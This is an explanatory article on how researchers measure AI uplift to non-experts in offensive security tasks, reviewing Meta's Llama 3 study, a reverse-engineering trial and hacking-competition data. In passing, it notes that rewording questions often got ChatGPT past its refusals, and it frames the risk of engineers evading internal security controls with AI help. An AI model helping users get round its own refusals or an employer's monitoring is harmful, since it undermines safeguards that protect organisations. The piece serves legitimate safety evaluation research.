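# Measured AI uplift to non-experts on offensive security tasks

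## What an uplift study measures and how to read one

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with the help of an AI system and what similar people achieve without it. Researchers measure it in fields including medicine and software engineering. In computer security, they focus on offensive tasks, which involve finding a weakness in a system, breaking in, and gaining control. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain these tasks and write code for them. AI companies and governments want to know how much this helps someone who could not do the work alone.

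Suppose 100 people with no hacking experience attempt the same exercise, 50 with a language model and 50 without. If 20 people in the first group and 10 in the second succeed, the success rates are 40% and 20%, and the uplift is 20 percentage points. The 40% alone would overstate the model's effect, because about half of the people who succeeded with the model would probably have succeeded without it. Researchers have run trials with human participants in cybersecurity. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), by Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute.

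For an employer, the specific question is whether an ordinary engineer could use AI to get around the company's internal security controls as well as an expert in offensive security could. These controls are the access rights, approvals, logging, monitoring and people responding to suspicious activity that limit what a company's own staff can do. An expert, meaning someone with professional or certified experience of offensive security, may know ways around some of them. An ordinary engineer, who writes software or runs servers but has never attacked anything, usually does not.

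### The tasks

Many studies use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are hacking exercises where participants retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", from a deliberately vulnerable system. Scoring is simple because a participant either retrieves the flag or does not. CTF competitions are also a common way into the security profession, though *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes complex tools and opaque ways of working as steep barriers for novices.

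An attack chain is a sequence of steps, each depending on the last, that leads from a first look at the target to the attacker's goal. Because every step has to succeed, a large gain at one step can produce only a small increase in the number of people who finish. Suppose a chain has five steps and a person has an 80% chance of success at each, so they finish about 33% of the time. AI help that made success at the first step certain but did nothing for the other four would raise this to only 41%, while help that raised the chance at every step to 90% would raise it to 59%.

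Privilege escalation is often one of the steps. It means moving from limited rights on a system to an administrator's rights. An intruder with an ordinary user's account can typically read that user's files, while an administrator can read everyone's and change how the system works.

All of these exercises stand in for real attacks, which researchers cannot ethically commission. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies of language models. One said of a cybersecurity study, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" The most common gap in realism is the lack of a defender. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, which a standard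 CTF challenge does not have.

### Choices that decide what a study can show

Here, a "novice" is a participant without offensive security skill, while a "technical participant" has computing skills, and sometimes a little security background, but is not an expert. Studies define these groups differently, so one study's novice may be another's technical participant. Researchers also cannot recruit criminals, the people of interest, so they recruit students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ.

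Participants also differ in their skill with AI, which is separate from their skill with computers. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Researchers can measure this skill beforehand, train everyone briefly, or balance it between the groups. If they do none of these, a low result may reflect inexperience with chatbots more than the model's limits.

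Uplift also depends on what the comparison group may use. If that group has only its own memory, some of the measured gain would have come from any search engine. A study that gives the group web access measures what AI adds to the web, which is closer to the choice a real attacker faces. But web access can also let the group use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that search engines increasingly have AI built in, and that participants can consult a commercial chatbot after hours. Some researchers limit the comparison group to the online resources of 2023 for this reason. Any help the group does get from AI usually shrinks the measured uplift.

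The form of the AI help matters at least as much. A chatbot answers questions, and the person carries out the steps. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can run commands, read the results and continue by itself. With a chatbot, a novice has to know what to ask, notice wrong answers and get the commands to work. An agent does much of this work, so a finding of little uplift from a chatbot may not hold for an agent built on the same model. Models also refuse some requests because of safety training or filters, so measured uplift depends on a model's safeguards as well as its knowledge.

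The results also depend on how much time participants have. A task that a beginner could finish in a week looks impossible in an afternoon. One interviewee complained to Paskov and colleagues that it is often unclear from the documents companies publish with their models whether participants had a day or a week.

Researchers can count completed tasks, count the stages each person reached, or time the work. Completion is the closest measure of the harm in question, but it can show little when nearly everyone fails. Counting stages captures partial progress, though reaching stage three of six doesn't help an attacker who can't reach stage four. Timing can hide a real gain in speed because researchers can time only those who finish. If AI helps weaker participants finish, their slow times raise the AI group's average, while similar participants in the other group don't finish and so aren't included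 in that group's average.

### Measuring the person and the model together

Most safety tests of AI models leave out the user, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues argue is a mistake in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). Benchmarks score the model alone on a fixed set of questions, and human raters judge its answers as outside observers. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, ends once they succeed, so it doesn't show whether a user could have acted on the output or found the same thing by searching. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring "harmful capability uplift" instead, which is the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

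An uplift study should have at least three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. Researchers most easily leave out the second. Without it, nobody can tell whether a successful pair collaborated or the person merely passed on the model's output. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) comes close to this design in another field, comparing unaided novices, novices with several language models, the models alone, and human experts. The expert group shows how far novices still are from expert performance, which uplift alone does not measure.

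### Randomised groups and crossover designs

If participants chose whether to use AI, the keenest and most skilled might choose it more often, and researchers could mistake their skill for uplift. A randomised trial prevents this by assigning the model at random. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance might produce. Randomisation cannot hide the treatment, however. Unlike patients who don't know whether their pill is a placebo, participants know whether they are using a chatbot, and those who expect it to help may try harder.

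In a crossover design, each person works both with and without AI. People vary greatly in hacking skill, and this design removes much of that variation by comparing each person's results with AI to their own results without it. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* says that, in theory, a crossover trial needs no more than half as many participants as a trial that assigns each person to only one condition.

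The drawback of testing the same people with and without AI is that the first session affects their scores in the second. Suppose, for illustration, that AI adds 15 points to a score and practice adds 10 points to whichever session comes second. If everybody works without AI first, the measured gain is 25 points, 10 of which come from practice. The usual remedy is to have half the participants start with AI. Their measured gain is only 5 points, because practice raises their score in the session without AI, and the average of the two groups' gains is the correct 15.

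That remedy fails if people remember what they learn from the AI. If those who start with the model learn techniques that raise their unaided score by 8 points, their apparent gain drops to minus 3, the average drops to 11, and the study understates the uplift. Statisticians call this a carryover effect. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* describes how some trials insert a "washout" period without treatment. This can work for a drug that leaves the body, but participants would still remember a hacking technique. Researchers also need two different tasks, since nobody can solve the same puzzle afresh. A document from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, describes an experiment on the psychology of hackers with paired CTF challenges. The challenges in each pair are similar in aim but different enough to limit the effect of learning, and the order of conditions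 is balanced between two groups.

### Points and ratios

If AI raises the share of people who succeed at a task from 20% to 50%, the uplift is 30 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.5. A rise from 2% to 5% has the same ratio but a gain of only 3 points. The choice of measure can also change which group appears to gain more. If AI raises novices from 10% to 25% and technical participants from 60% to 80%, the technical participants gain more in points (20 against 15), but the novices gain more as a ratio (2.5 against 1.3). Claims of "skill-levelling", the pattern in which AI raises weaker performers more than stronger ones, therefore depend on whether uplift is measured in points or as a ratio.

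Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio U = HAI / H, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people alone. It can be used to compare studies that score performance in different units. When nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and U becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

The flag is a reasonable idea but unreliable in small studies. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, a group of 40 has about a one-in-eight chance of containing no one who does, and a single success in the AI group then makes the ratio infinite. The unaided success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety, but if 20% of people succeed unaided, everyone with AI would have to succeed to reach it. It is best to have both success rates, because readers can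 use them to calculate both the difference in percentage points and the ratio.

### What a small study can miss

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when a difference at least that large would occur no more than 5% of the time if AI had no effect. Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real difference of that size.

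Here is an illustrative example. A study has 40 people in each group, and 20% of those without AI succeed. How big must the true gain be for the study to detect it reliably? Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI. The values z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.842 for 80% power. For a rise from 20% to 50%, the first term is 7.85, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 and the divisor is 0.09, so n is 36. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) has a slightly stricter formula, which gives 39. Forty people per group are therefore just enough to detect a gain of about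 30 points, with almost no margin for dropouts.

Hickey and colleagues note that, as a rule, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. For a rise in beginners' success rate from 20% to 35%, the formula gives 136 people per group, and a study with 40 per group would detect that rise only about one time in three. Yet a tool that produced such a rise would surely interest a security team.

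So "not statistically significant" does not mean "no effect". If the study ends with 8 successes out of 40 without AI and 14 out of 40 with it, the 15-point gap is not significant. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about minus 4 to plus 34 points, which includes both no uplift and a very large one. Trained researchers often misread such results. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles and estimated that 76% to 85% of those discussing a non-significant finding treated it as a sign of no effect.

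Researchers need a different test to support a claim of "no meaningful uplift". *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends equivalence tests, among other methods. Researchers first choose the smallest gain that would matter, say 10 points, and claim there is no meaningful uplift only if the data rule out a gain that large or larger. The imaginary study above would fail this test by a wide margin.

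Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to run such tests routinely and to have 95% power, because in safety work missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. In the worked example, that would mean 60 people per group to detect the same 30-point gain. Past studies have fallen well short of this standard. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks, only one of them in cybersecurity. Six found no significant effect, and some of the groups had as few as eight or ten people.

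### Models that change under the researcher's hands

The company behind a language model may change it partway through a study without announcement. Of the nine difficulties Paskov and colleagues list, they rate only this one as specific to language models. The expert with the cybersecurity study had found that publicly available models were willing to run code and install tools at the planning stage but later refused far more often, and the earlier version was no longer available. If such a change reaches every participant in the AI group at the same point in their work, the comparison with the other group may still be valid, but it applies to a changing product. If it reaches only some of them, they have in effect received different treatments. The interviewees wanted companies to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study.

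Modest remedies for cheating include locked-down laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit to forbidden AI use without penalty. A bonus for success makes participants try as hard as a real attacker might, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat by using a chatbot.

The interviews also have limits. Only one of the 16 experts worked at an AI company, nearly all were at US institutions, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025, about nine months before the May 2026 version of the paper.

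Trials involve the same sort of delay, because researchers have to recruit new people to test each new model, whereas they can rerun a benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks. This might work once there are enough good trials to fit such a prediction, but there are few so far. One expert in the interviews said that a trial measures how well people use a particular model now, while those deciding whether to release it want to know how well people will use it after a few years of practice.

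## Meta's 2024 study of its own employees

One of the first experiments to test people in this area had only four participants. *Hacking with AI* (Hamin and Scott, 2024), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, describes how they played online games that teach basic hacking over a week in June 2023. Three had never written code, and the fourth had three years of coding experience. In one game they searched a remote server for hidden files and passwords, and in the other they tried to get hidden information out of a website. On each level, a participant used either ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, or Google and other web resources.

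ChatGPT helped most when participants knew what they wanted to do and only needed the right command. It helped less on the later, open-ended levels, where it also refused more questions, although rewording a question often produced an answer. Wrong answers were a bigger problem because participants couldn't recognise them. In one case ChatGPT returned a string with 25 of its 30 characters correct, including those at both ends, so the error was easy to miss. One participant spent more than an hour on the wrong path because of a similar mistake, and called the ease of asking ChatGPT "kind of a false comfort". Hamin and Scott timed each level, but averages from four people would mean little, so their experiment is more useful for showing how a chatbot can fail a beginner than for measuring uplift.

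A year later, Meta ran a much larger study with 62 of its own employees. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which tested whether Llama 3 405B, the largest Llama 3 model, helped people break into practice machines. Meta reported it as part of the model's testing when it released the model publicly in July 2024. Newer models have long since overtaken Llama 3 405B, but the participants are still of interest because half were technical staff with no offensive security expertise, at a company that builds frontier AI models. This makes them similar to the ordinary engineer an employer might worry about.

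### How the study worked

Meta advertised the study in internal interest groups, only some of which were about security. Of the 141 volunteers, 97 were eligible, meaning they worked full time at Meta, knew how to use a Linux terminal and lived in a country where Meta had approved the research. Meta scheduled 85 of them, and 62 completed the study.

The researchers sorted the volunteers into 31 experts and 31 novices based on their self-reported experience of offensive security. The criteria for expertise included professional work in attacking systems, experience of CTF competitions that imitate real break-ins, and practical hacking certifications. Wan and colleagues call everyone else a novice, "regardless of job role", so the novices could have included someone who defended Meta's networks professionally but had never attacked one. All the novices could use a Linux terminal, so they are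 better described as technical participants.

Each session lasted two and a half hours and took place over a video call, with staff on hand to help. In the first hour, participants attacked one machine with a search engine and standard hacking tools. After a five-to-ten-minute break, they attacked a different machine with the same resources plus a chatbot running Llama 3 405B. They used an unmoderated version of the model, so refusals were probably less of an obstacle than they had been with ChatGPT. The chatbot had no connection to the machines, so participants copied text back and forth. Nobody told them which model they were using or how much to rely on it.

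Both targets came from Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking. Its users had mostly placed the two machines in the three easiest of the site's ten difficulty categories. To finish, a participant had to pass through four phases:

1. find out what services the target was running
2. identify a weakness
3. exploit it to run commands as an ordinary user
4. escalate privileges to run commands as an administrator.

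Participants timed themselves and reported when they completed each phase. The study's lead researcher then read the records of what they typed and removed any phase that did not meet a fixed standard. This check was sensible because beginners can easily believe they have found the weakness when they haven't.

### What happened

The technical participants did somewhat better in the hour with the chatbot, while the experts completed slightly fewer phases.

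| Group | Change in phases completed with AI | Average time saved per phase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical participants (31) | +22% (from 32 to 39) | 9 min 12 s | 0.34 |
| Experts (31) | −6% | 1 min 44 s | 0.75 |

The 22% gain started from a very low base. Without the model, 31 people completed 32 phases in total, about one each. With it, the average rose to about 1.3, which raised the share of possible phases completed from 26% to 31%. None of the technical participants completed the fourth phase in either hour.

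The nine-minute figure is also limited because it excludes anyone who reached a checkpoint only with the chatbot's help. Wan and colleagues add that the technical participants may have gone faster only in phases that would not have taken them much longer without the chatbot.

The p-values come from a log-rank test, which compares how quickly people completed phases with and without the model. Unlike the average times, the test also accounts for people who never completed a phase. A p-value of 0.34 means that if the model had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time.

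In a survey afterwards, 22 of the 31 technical participants said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, compared with 17 of the 31 experts. The same number of technical participants said it had reduced their mental effort, which was the only favourable answer to reach statistical significance. The time people saved had almost no correlation (0.04) with how much they thought the model had helped them reach their goals.

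One participant with offensive experience complained that the model "performed poorly in identifying specific exploits to attempt". This fits the results of a separate test in which Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 405B and three other models attack a Windows server without human involvement. Over 85 runs, the models could identify the services running on the server, but their attempts to exploit weaknesses failed. The set-up was simple, and the models might have done more with a better one. Still, the results suggest that the chatbot could help least in the later phases, where the technical participants most needed help.

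### The chatbot always came second

Meta randomised which machine each person attacked first, so a difference in difficulty between the two machines is unlikely to explain the gain. But everyone worked without the chatbot first, so they had already had an hour of practice when they started using it.

Practice probably helped most in the first phase. The tools for finding out what services a machine is running are much the same for any machine, so someone who struggled with them in the first hour would have been quicker in the second even without a chatbot. Participants had also become familiar with the attack computer and the format of the exercise. Practice may therefore account for some of the nine minutes and some of the seven extra phases.

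Other features of the design could have hidden a benefit. Participants may have been tired by the second hour. Some sessions also started late or overran, so people with meetings to get to may have felt rushed, although they still had the full 60 minutes. One person was reluctant to interrupt the chatbot's long answers, thinking the researchers would want to see the complete output. Wan and colleagues reproduce one reply that took 37 seconds to generate, and waiting for dozens like it would have used up a good part of the hour.

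The experts worked in the same order and completed fewer phases in their second hour. This is weak evidence that practice made little difference to the non-experts, because an expert has much less to learn from an hour on an easy machine. Seven of the experts also did their second hour on a later day because of an outage.

Nobody knows how large any of these effects were. The true gain for the technical participants could be smaller than 22%, or larger.

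### How large an effect the study could have missed

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their study could detect only large effects. They wanted more participants but did not have enough volunteers, Hack The Box accounts or staff to run the sessions.

A rough calculation shows how large an effect would have to be. For a log-rank test that compares two conditions of equal size, the smallest ratio of completion rates that a study can reliably detect is approximately:

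R = exp(2(z₁ + z₂) / √D)

D is the total number of phases completed in the two hours, and z₁ and z₂ are again 1.96 and 0.842. The technical participants completed 32 + 39 = 71 phases, which gives a ratio of about 1.9. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting the chatbot's effect only if the chatbot nearly doubled the rate at which people completed phases.

Applied to the p-value of 0.34, the same approximation gives a rough 95% confidence interval that runs from the chatbot slowing people down by about a fifth to it doubling their speed. This treats every phase as independent, which is not quite right when one person completes several, but it gives a fair idea of the uncertainty.

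Meta's descriptions of the result differ in strength. The main text of *CYBERSECEVAL 3* calls the uplift for both groups "negligible". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper introducing the models, calls it "insignificant", which many readers would take to mean small. In the appendix to *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, however, Wan and colleagues write that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the difference came from the model, chance or bias. The appendix is more reliable, because the study was too small to rule out a real benefit.

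### What it says about engineers

All the participants worked at Meta, which Wan and colleagues list as a limitation because Meta employees may not resemble typical attackers. For a question about engineers, this is more of an advantage, since the participants used computers professionally and were interested enough to volunteer. None of the 31 technical participants took full control of an easy practice machine within an hour, even with help from Llama 3 405B. This is reasonable evidence that in mid-2024 a chatbot could not quickly turn most engineers into competent attackers.

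"Most" matters here because, when nobody out of 31 succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, which would be hundreds of people in a company with thousands of engineers. An hour is also very little time. An engineer who wanted to get around their employer's controls could spend weeks reading about one system and going back to the chatbot whenever they got stuck. The study can't show how much a chatbot would help over that period.

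The study also provides little evidence about internal controls. The participants began outside an unfamiliar machine and spent most of their effort finding out what was on it and looking for a way in. An engineer usually already has an account on the company's systems and knows something about how they work, so they start near the end of the third of the study's four phases, with only privilege escalation left.

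The technical participants completed 39 phases in the hour with the chatbot. If each of them did the phases in order, at most 13 could have started the fourth, and the real number was probably much lower. The study therefore contains almost no evidence on whether AI helps an engineer with the step that would matter most to them. Participants also didn't have to avoid a security team, as someone working against their employer's monitoring would.

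The result is also specific to one model and one way of using it, with a person copying text in and out of a chatbot. In RAND's later trial, Aguirre and colleagues used stronger models from 2025 and again found mostly insignificant uplift in completing whole attack chains. By 2026, though, Sperisen and colleagues had concluded that AI agents were making offensive skills available to far more people, including non-experts.

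## Novices and experts reverse engineering software with AI help

Meta's participants tried to break into machines, which takes several skills. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied only one of those skills, reverse engineering, and found a much larger benefit from AI than Meta's study did. With AI, less experienced participants understood programs about twice as fast, at a rate that did not differ significantly from the experts'. The study won a Distinguished Paper Award at NDSS, an academic conference on computer security.

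### What reverse engineering involves

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled version alone. Programmers write source code with meaningful names and explanatory comments, most of which disappear when a compiler turns the code into instructions for the processor. A decompiler can turn those instructions back into something like source code, but a function (a block of code that does one job) that the programmer called "check password" may come back with only a number for a name. The reverse engineer has to read the code to work out what each function is for. Security staff do this to understand malware and find flaws, and software pirates do it to remove copy protection.

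In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues (2022) measured how much experience matters by giving 72 people two small programs to analyse without AI. The experts took 92 minutes on average and the novices 340. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because solving time helped determine who counted as an expert. But average time also fell with how often participants said they did reverse engineering, from 301 minutes for those who did it least to 40 minutes for the three who did it every day.

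Experts did better partly because they knew what to ignore. The two programs contained 155 short blocks of code, of which only 94 mattered for the solution. The median expert never looked at 24 of the blocks, while the median novice skipped only 6. A language model might give novices some of this ability by summarising a function in a sentence, which would help them decide whether to read it.

### How the study worked

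Basque and colleagues recruited students, university researchers and staff from cybersecurity companies, and analysed the results of 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices. The experts averaged six years of reverse engineering experience and the novices averaged two, so the novices were inexperienced only compared with the experts. An ordinary engineer who has never used a decompiler would start with less skill.

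Each participant analysed two programs that the researchers had written for the study. One imitated a network server, and the other was a file manager that encrypts its users' files. Each program had 26 functions, about 450 lines of source code, and deliberate weaknesses that would let an attacker read a hidden flag. Participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could do this, but did not have to retrieve the flag themselves. They had to work by reading the code, without running the programs.

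Each participant analysed one program with AI features and one without. The researchers randomised both the order of the programs and which one came with AI, so, unlike in Meta's study, practice did not consistently favour the AI sessions. The features were built into the decompiler. Participants could click on a function and ask a model to summarise it, suggest names, recognise a standard algorithm or look for vulnerabilities, and they could ask other questions in a chat box. The default model was GPT-4o, and the alternatives, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were of a similar generation. All are now far behind the best models.

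Participants worked remotely and in their own time, which made it possible to recruit busy experts. The researchers recorded 109 hours of work, but the recordings covered only the study's virtual desktop. A participant could have consulted a chatbot on another device during the session without AI, which would have made the measured uplift too small.

The two programs were meant to be equally difficult, and without AI, participants' scores on them did not differ significantly. The paper's text reports that 87% of participants agreed the programs were similarly difficult, but its table of survey answers shows 31 of 48 (65%) agreeing and 12 disagreeing. Across all sessions, both groups scored more than a point higher on the server. Random assignment should roughly balance this difference between the sessions with and without AI, but it may not do so very well in a group of 24.

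### Points per minute

Two researchers scored each write-up from 0 to 8, with seven points for specifics such as naming an algorithm or identifying a weakness, and one for a fully correct solution. They agreed on 98% of the individual points.

The main measure was the "understanding rate", which is the score divided by the minutes spent. Suppose one participant explains a program completely in 80 minutes and earns all 8 points, for a rate of 0.10 points per minute. Another stops after 20 minutes, having recognised three standard algorithms but found no weakness, and earns 3 points. The second participant does better on this measure, with a rate of 0.15.

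Participants chose when to stop, which could easily have affected the results. Basque and colleagues estimated that experts would need up to an hour to solve each program and novices up to two hours. The novices averaged about 70 minutes, hardly longer than the experts' 67, and earned about 3 points out of 8. Many of them must have stopped well before they understood the whole program.

The scoring also gave points for naming standard algorithms, which language models do well. These made up three of the eight points for the server and two of the eight for the file manager. On either program, a write-up could earn four points, more than the average novice scored, by describing what the program did and which algorithms it used, without identifying any weaknesses.

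### Who gained

With AI, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute. Basque and colleagues calculate the increase as about 98%, which is more than these figures suggest but possible because both are rounded. The p-value was 0.03, just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A rough calculation from that p-value gives a range of about 10% to 180% for the true gain.

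The experts' average rate rose only slightly, and the difference was not significant. This is an example of skill-levelling.

The AI was most useful for recognising standard algorithms, such as common encryption or compression methods. Models named these functions correctly 85% of the time, and people 66%. The paper describes this difference as significant but gives a p-value of 0.4, presumably a typo for 0.04. On the other functions, which were specific to the two programs, models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

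This may explain why the experts gained so little. With AI, they got through four functions containing standard algorithms more than twice as fast, but they spent at least three times as long on two functions with custom code. Basque and colleagues think the experts moved their effort from the routine parts to the unusual ones, which left their overall rate about the same. A novice might have spent a long time on the routine parts, so a quick answer there would have saved them more time.

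### Did the novices catch up with the experts?

Basque and colleagues write that novices with AI reached expert levels. They base this on finding no significant difference between these novices' rate and that of experts, whether or not the experts had AI. As with Meta's study, this does not prove that the rates were equal, and the researchers did not run an equivalence test.

A rough calculation shows how large a gap the study could have missed. With AI, the ten best participants averaged 0.17 points per minute, the ten worst averaged 0.02 and all 48 averaged 0.08. These figures imply that the standard deviation, a measure of how much people varied, was at least 0.05. For two groups of n people with standard deviation s, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately:

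difference = (z₁ + z₂) × s × √(2/n)

With z₁ and z₂ again 1.96 and 0.842, s = 0.05 and n = 24, this comes to 0.04 points per minute. If the novices' true rate with AI was 0.07 and the experts' was 0.11, the study would still have had about a one-in-five chance of finding no significant difference.

AI seems to have brought some novices up to the experts' speed but left others far behind. Five of the ten best performers with AI were novices, but so were nine of the ten worst. If novices and experts had been equally likely to end up among the worst ten, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time.

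### Figures that don't match

The paper gives two figures for the novices' rate without AI. The main result uses 0.04, but an earlier check that the experts were better uses 0.06. If 0.06 were correct, the rise to 0.07 would be a gain of only about 17%.

The same earlier passage gives the scores without AI as 3.12 for novices and 4.79 for experts, but these match the averages for all sessions, with and without AI, calculated from a table elsewhere in the paper. Basque and colleagues probably labelled figures for all sessions as figures for the sessions without AI. Otherwise, AI made no difference to either group's average score and all of its benefit was in speed, which would be quite a coincidence in both groups. Mislabelling would also explain the 0.06, which is close to the average of 0.04 and 0.07, and the 98% gain would stand.

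Basque and colleagues don't give separate scores for the sessions with AI, so readers can't tell whether AI helped novices understand more or just finish sooner. The overall averages allow a rough estimate. If AI doubled the novices' scores and left their times unchanged, they scored about 2.1 without it and 4.2 with it. If it halved their times and left their scores unchanged, they scored about 3.1 both ways. In both cases, novices with AI explained less of the program than the experts, whose overall average was 4.8.

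### Where the AI got in the way

With AI, the average number of names, comments and other labels in the code rose from 41 to 67 for novices and from 54 to 84 for experts. Participants who added more labels by hand tended to understand the program better, but the number the AI added had no such relationship with understanding. Basque and colleagues conclude that many of the AI's labels were clutter. They also suggest that choosing a name makes a person decide what a function does, and that people lose this benefit when the AI chooses the name. It could also be that people find a function easier to name once they understand it.

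The vulnerability feature caused more serious problems. Three participants described a nonexistent flaw in the server that a model had suggested. Each had spent more than three times as long as average on the function concerned. Basque and colleagues add in their conference talk that all three submitted an incorrect solution early. Stopping early reduces the minutes counted in the understanding rate, so this main measure may understate the harm.

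Participants who used the vulnerability feature more tended to score lower (correlation −0.35). This is weaker evidence, because people who are already stuck may be more likely to ask the AI where the flaw is. Similarly, the best performers asked about each function fewer times, usually on their first visit, but they may have needed only one answer because they understood it.

The talk also gives a rate of 3 hallucinations, or things the AI made up, in 1,517 responses. That surely understates how often the AI was wrong, because it counts only inventions that ended up in a write-up. At least one expert rejected a false report of a flaw. Of the 96 write-ups, 20 contained a mistake of some kind, and half of those came from sessions without AI. EURECOM, the French research institute where one of the authors works, therefore exaggerates the problem in an online summary, which states that AI suggestions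 led participants to false ideas in about 20% of sessions.

### Understanding a program and attacking it

Besides understanding a program, an attacker has to find a flaw in it, confirm that the flaw is real, exploit it on a running system and use the exploit to get something they want. Reading code faster helps with only some of these steps.

The study by Basque and colleagues covered only the early part of reverse engineering. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020) watched 16 reverse engineers and divided their work into three phases. Reverse engineers first get an overview of the program and then scan its parts, mostly by reading code. Finally, they test their ideas with focused experiments, usually by running the program. Basque and colleagues did not let participants run anything, so nobody could do the third phase in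 the usual way. This may also have made the invented flaws more harmful, because running the program is one way to discover that a flaw isn't there.

Finding flaws also depends on experience. *WIP: Understanding Vulnerability Discovery in Expert and Novice Binary Analysts' Behavior* describes an experiment in which novices looking for flaws in compiled programs concentrated on common types, while experts searched more widely. Novices therefore need the most help finding flaws, the task on which the AI in Basque and colleagues' study was least reliable.

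Newer tools may have changed this. *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, a post on the website of the decompiler company Hex-Rays, describes a 2026 hacking contest. It was written by a developer of BinSync, the software that Basque and colleagues used to record their participants' work. None of the developer's teammates had a decompiler open. AI agents were doing the reverse engineering, while the people suggested approaches and rejected attacks that didn't work. This is one person's account of an experienced team, so it is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the same agents.

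With an agent, a person might complete a task without understanding it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), which studied ordinary programming, found that people who built websites with coding agents understood the results less well than people who used a chatbot, even after the researchers controlled for how well each person did the task. If the same is true of hacking, a test of understanding could underestimate what a novice with an agent can do. Basque and colleagues tested people who read the code themselves and asked a model for help, so "expert level" in their study means explaining parts of an unfamiliar program at about an expert's speed. Even the experts averaged only 4.8 points out of 8, and none of the 48 participants had to carry out an attack.

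## Hacking competitions that compare teams with and without AI

Players in capture-the-flag competitions score only by retrieving the flag, so they often have to carry out an attack, which participants in Basque and colleagues' study did not have to do. By late 2025, many players were also using AI agents, whereas Meta's participants had only a chatbot.

The largest comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition held in November 2025 by Hack The Box, whose practice machines Meta used. It had 36 challenges in nine areas of security, at four levels of difficulty. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, Hack The Box's briefing for heads of corporate security, compares 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. These totals include only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

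### Results by rank

About 73% of the AI teams (87) solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams (441). Among higher-ranked teams, the AI teams had a smaller advantage in solving challenges but a larger advantage in speed.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate ÷ human-only teams' | AI teams' speed ÷ human-only teams' |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | – |
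| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. Three challenges defeated every AI team.

A few teams' results on very hard challenges can strongly affect the overall ratio of 3.2, because Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate on each challenge and then averaged these ratios. Suppose hundreds of teams solve an easy challenge, including 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams, which gives a ratio of 2. If just two teams of each kind solve a very hard challenge, its ratio is 8, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. The average of the two ratios is then 5.

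Hack The Box also reports a much smaller gap among teams that solved at least one challenge. In that group, AI teams solved 27% of the 36 challenges and human-only teams solved 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Much of the difference between 1.7 and 3.2 comes from the 517 human-only teams that attempted something and solved nothing. Some of these teams may have been beginners whom an agent would have helped, while others may have looked briefly at one challenge and not returned.

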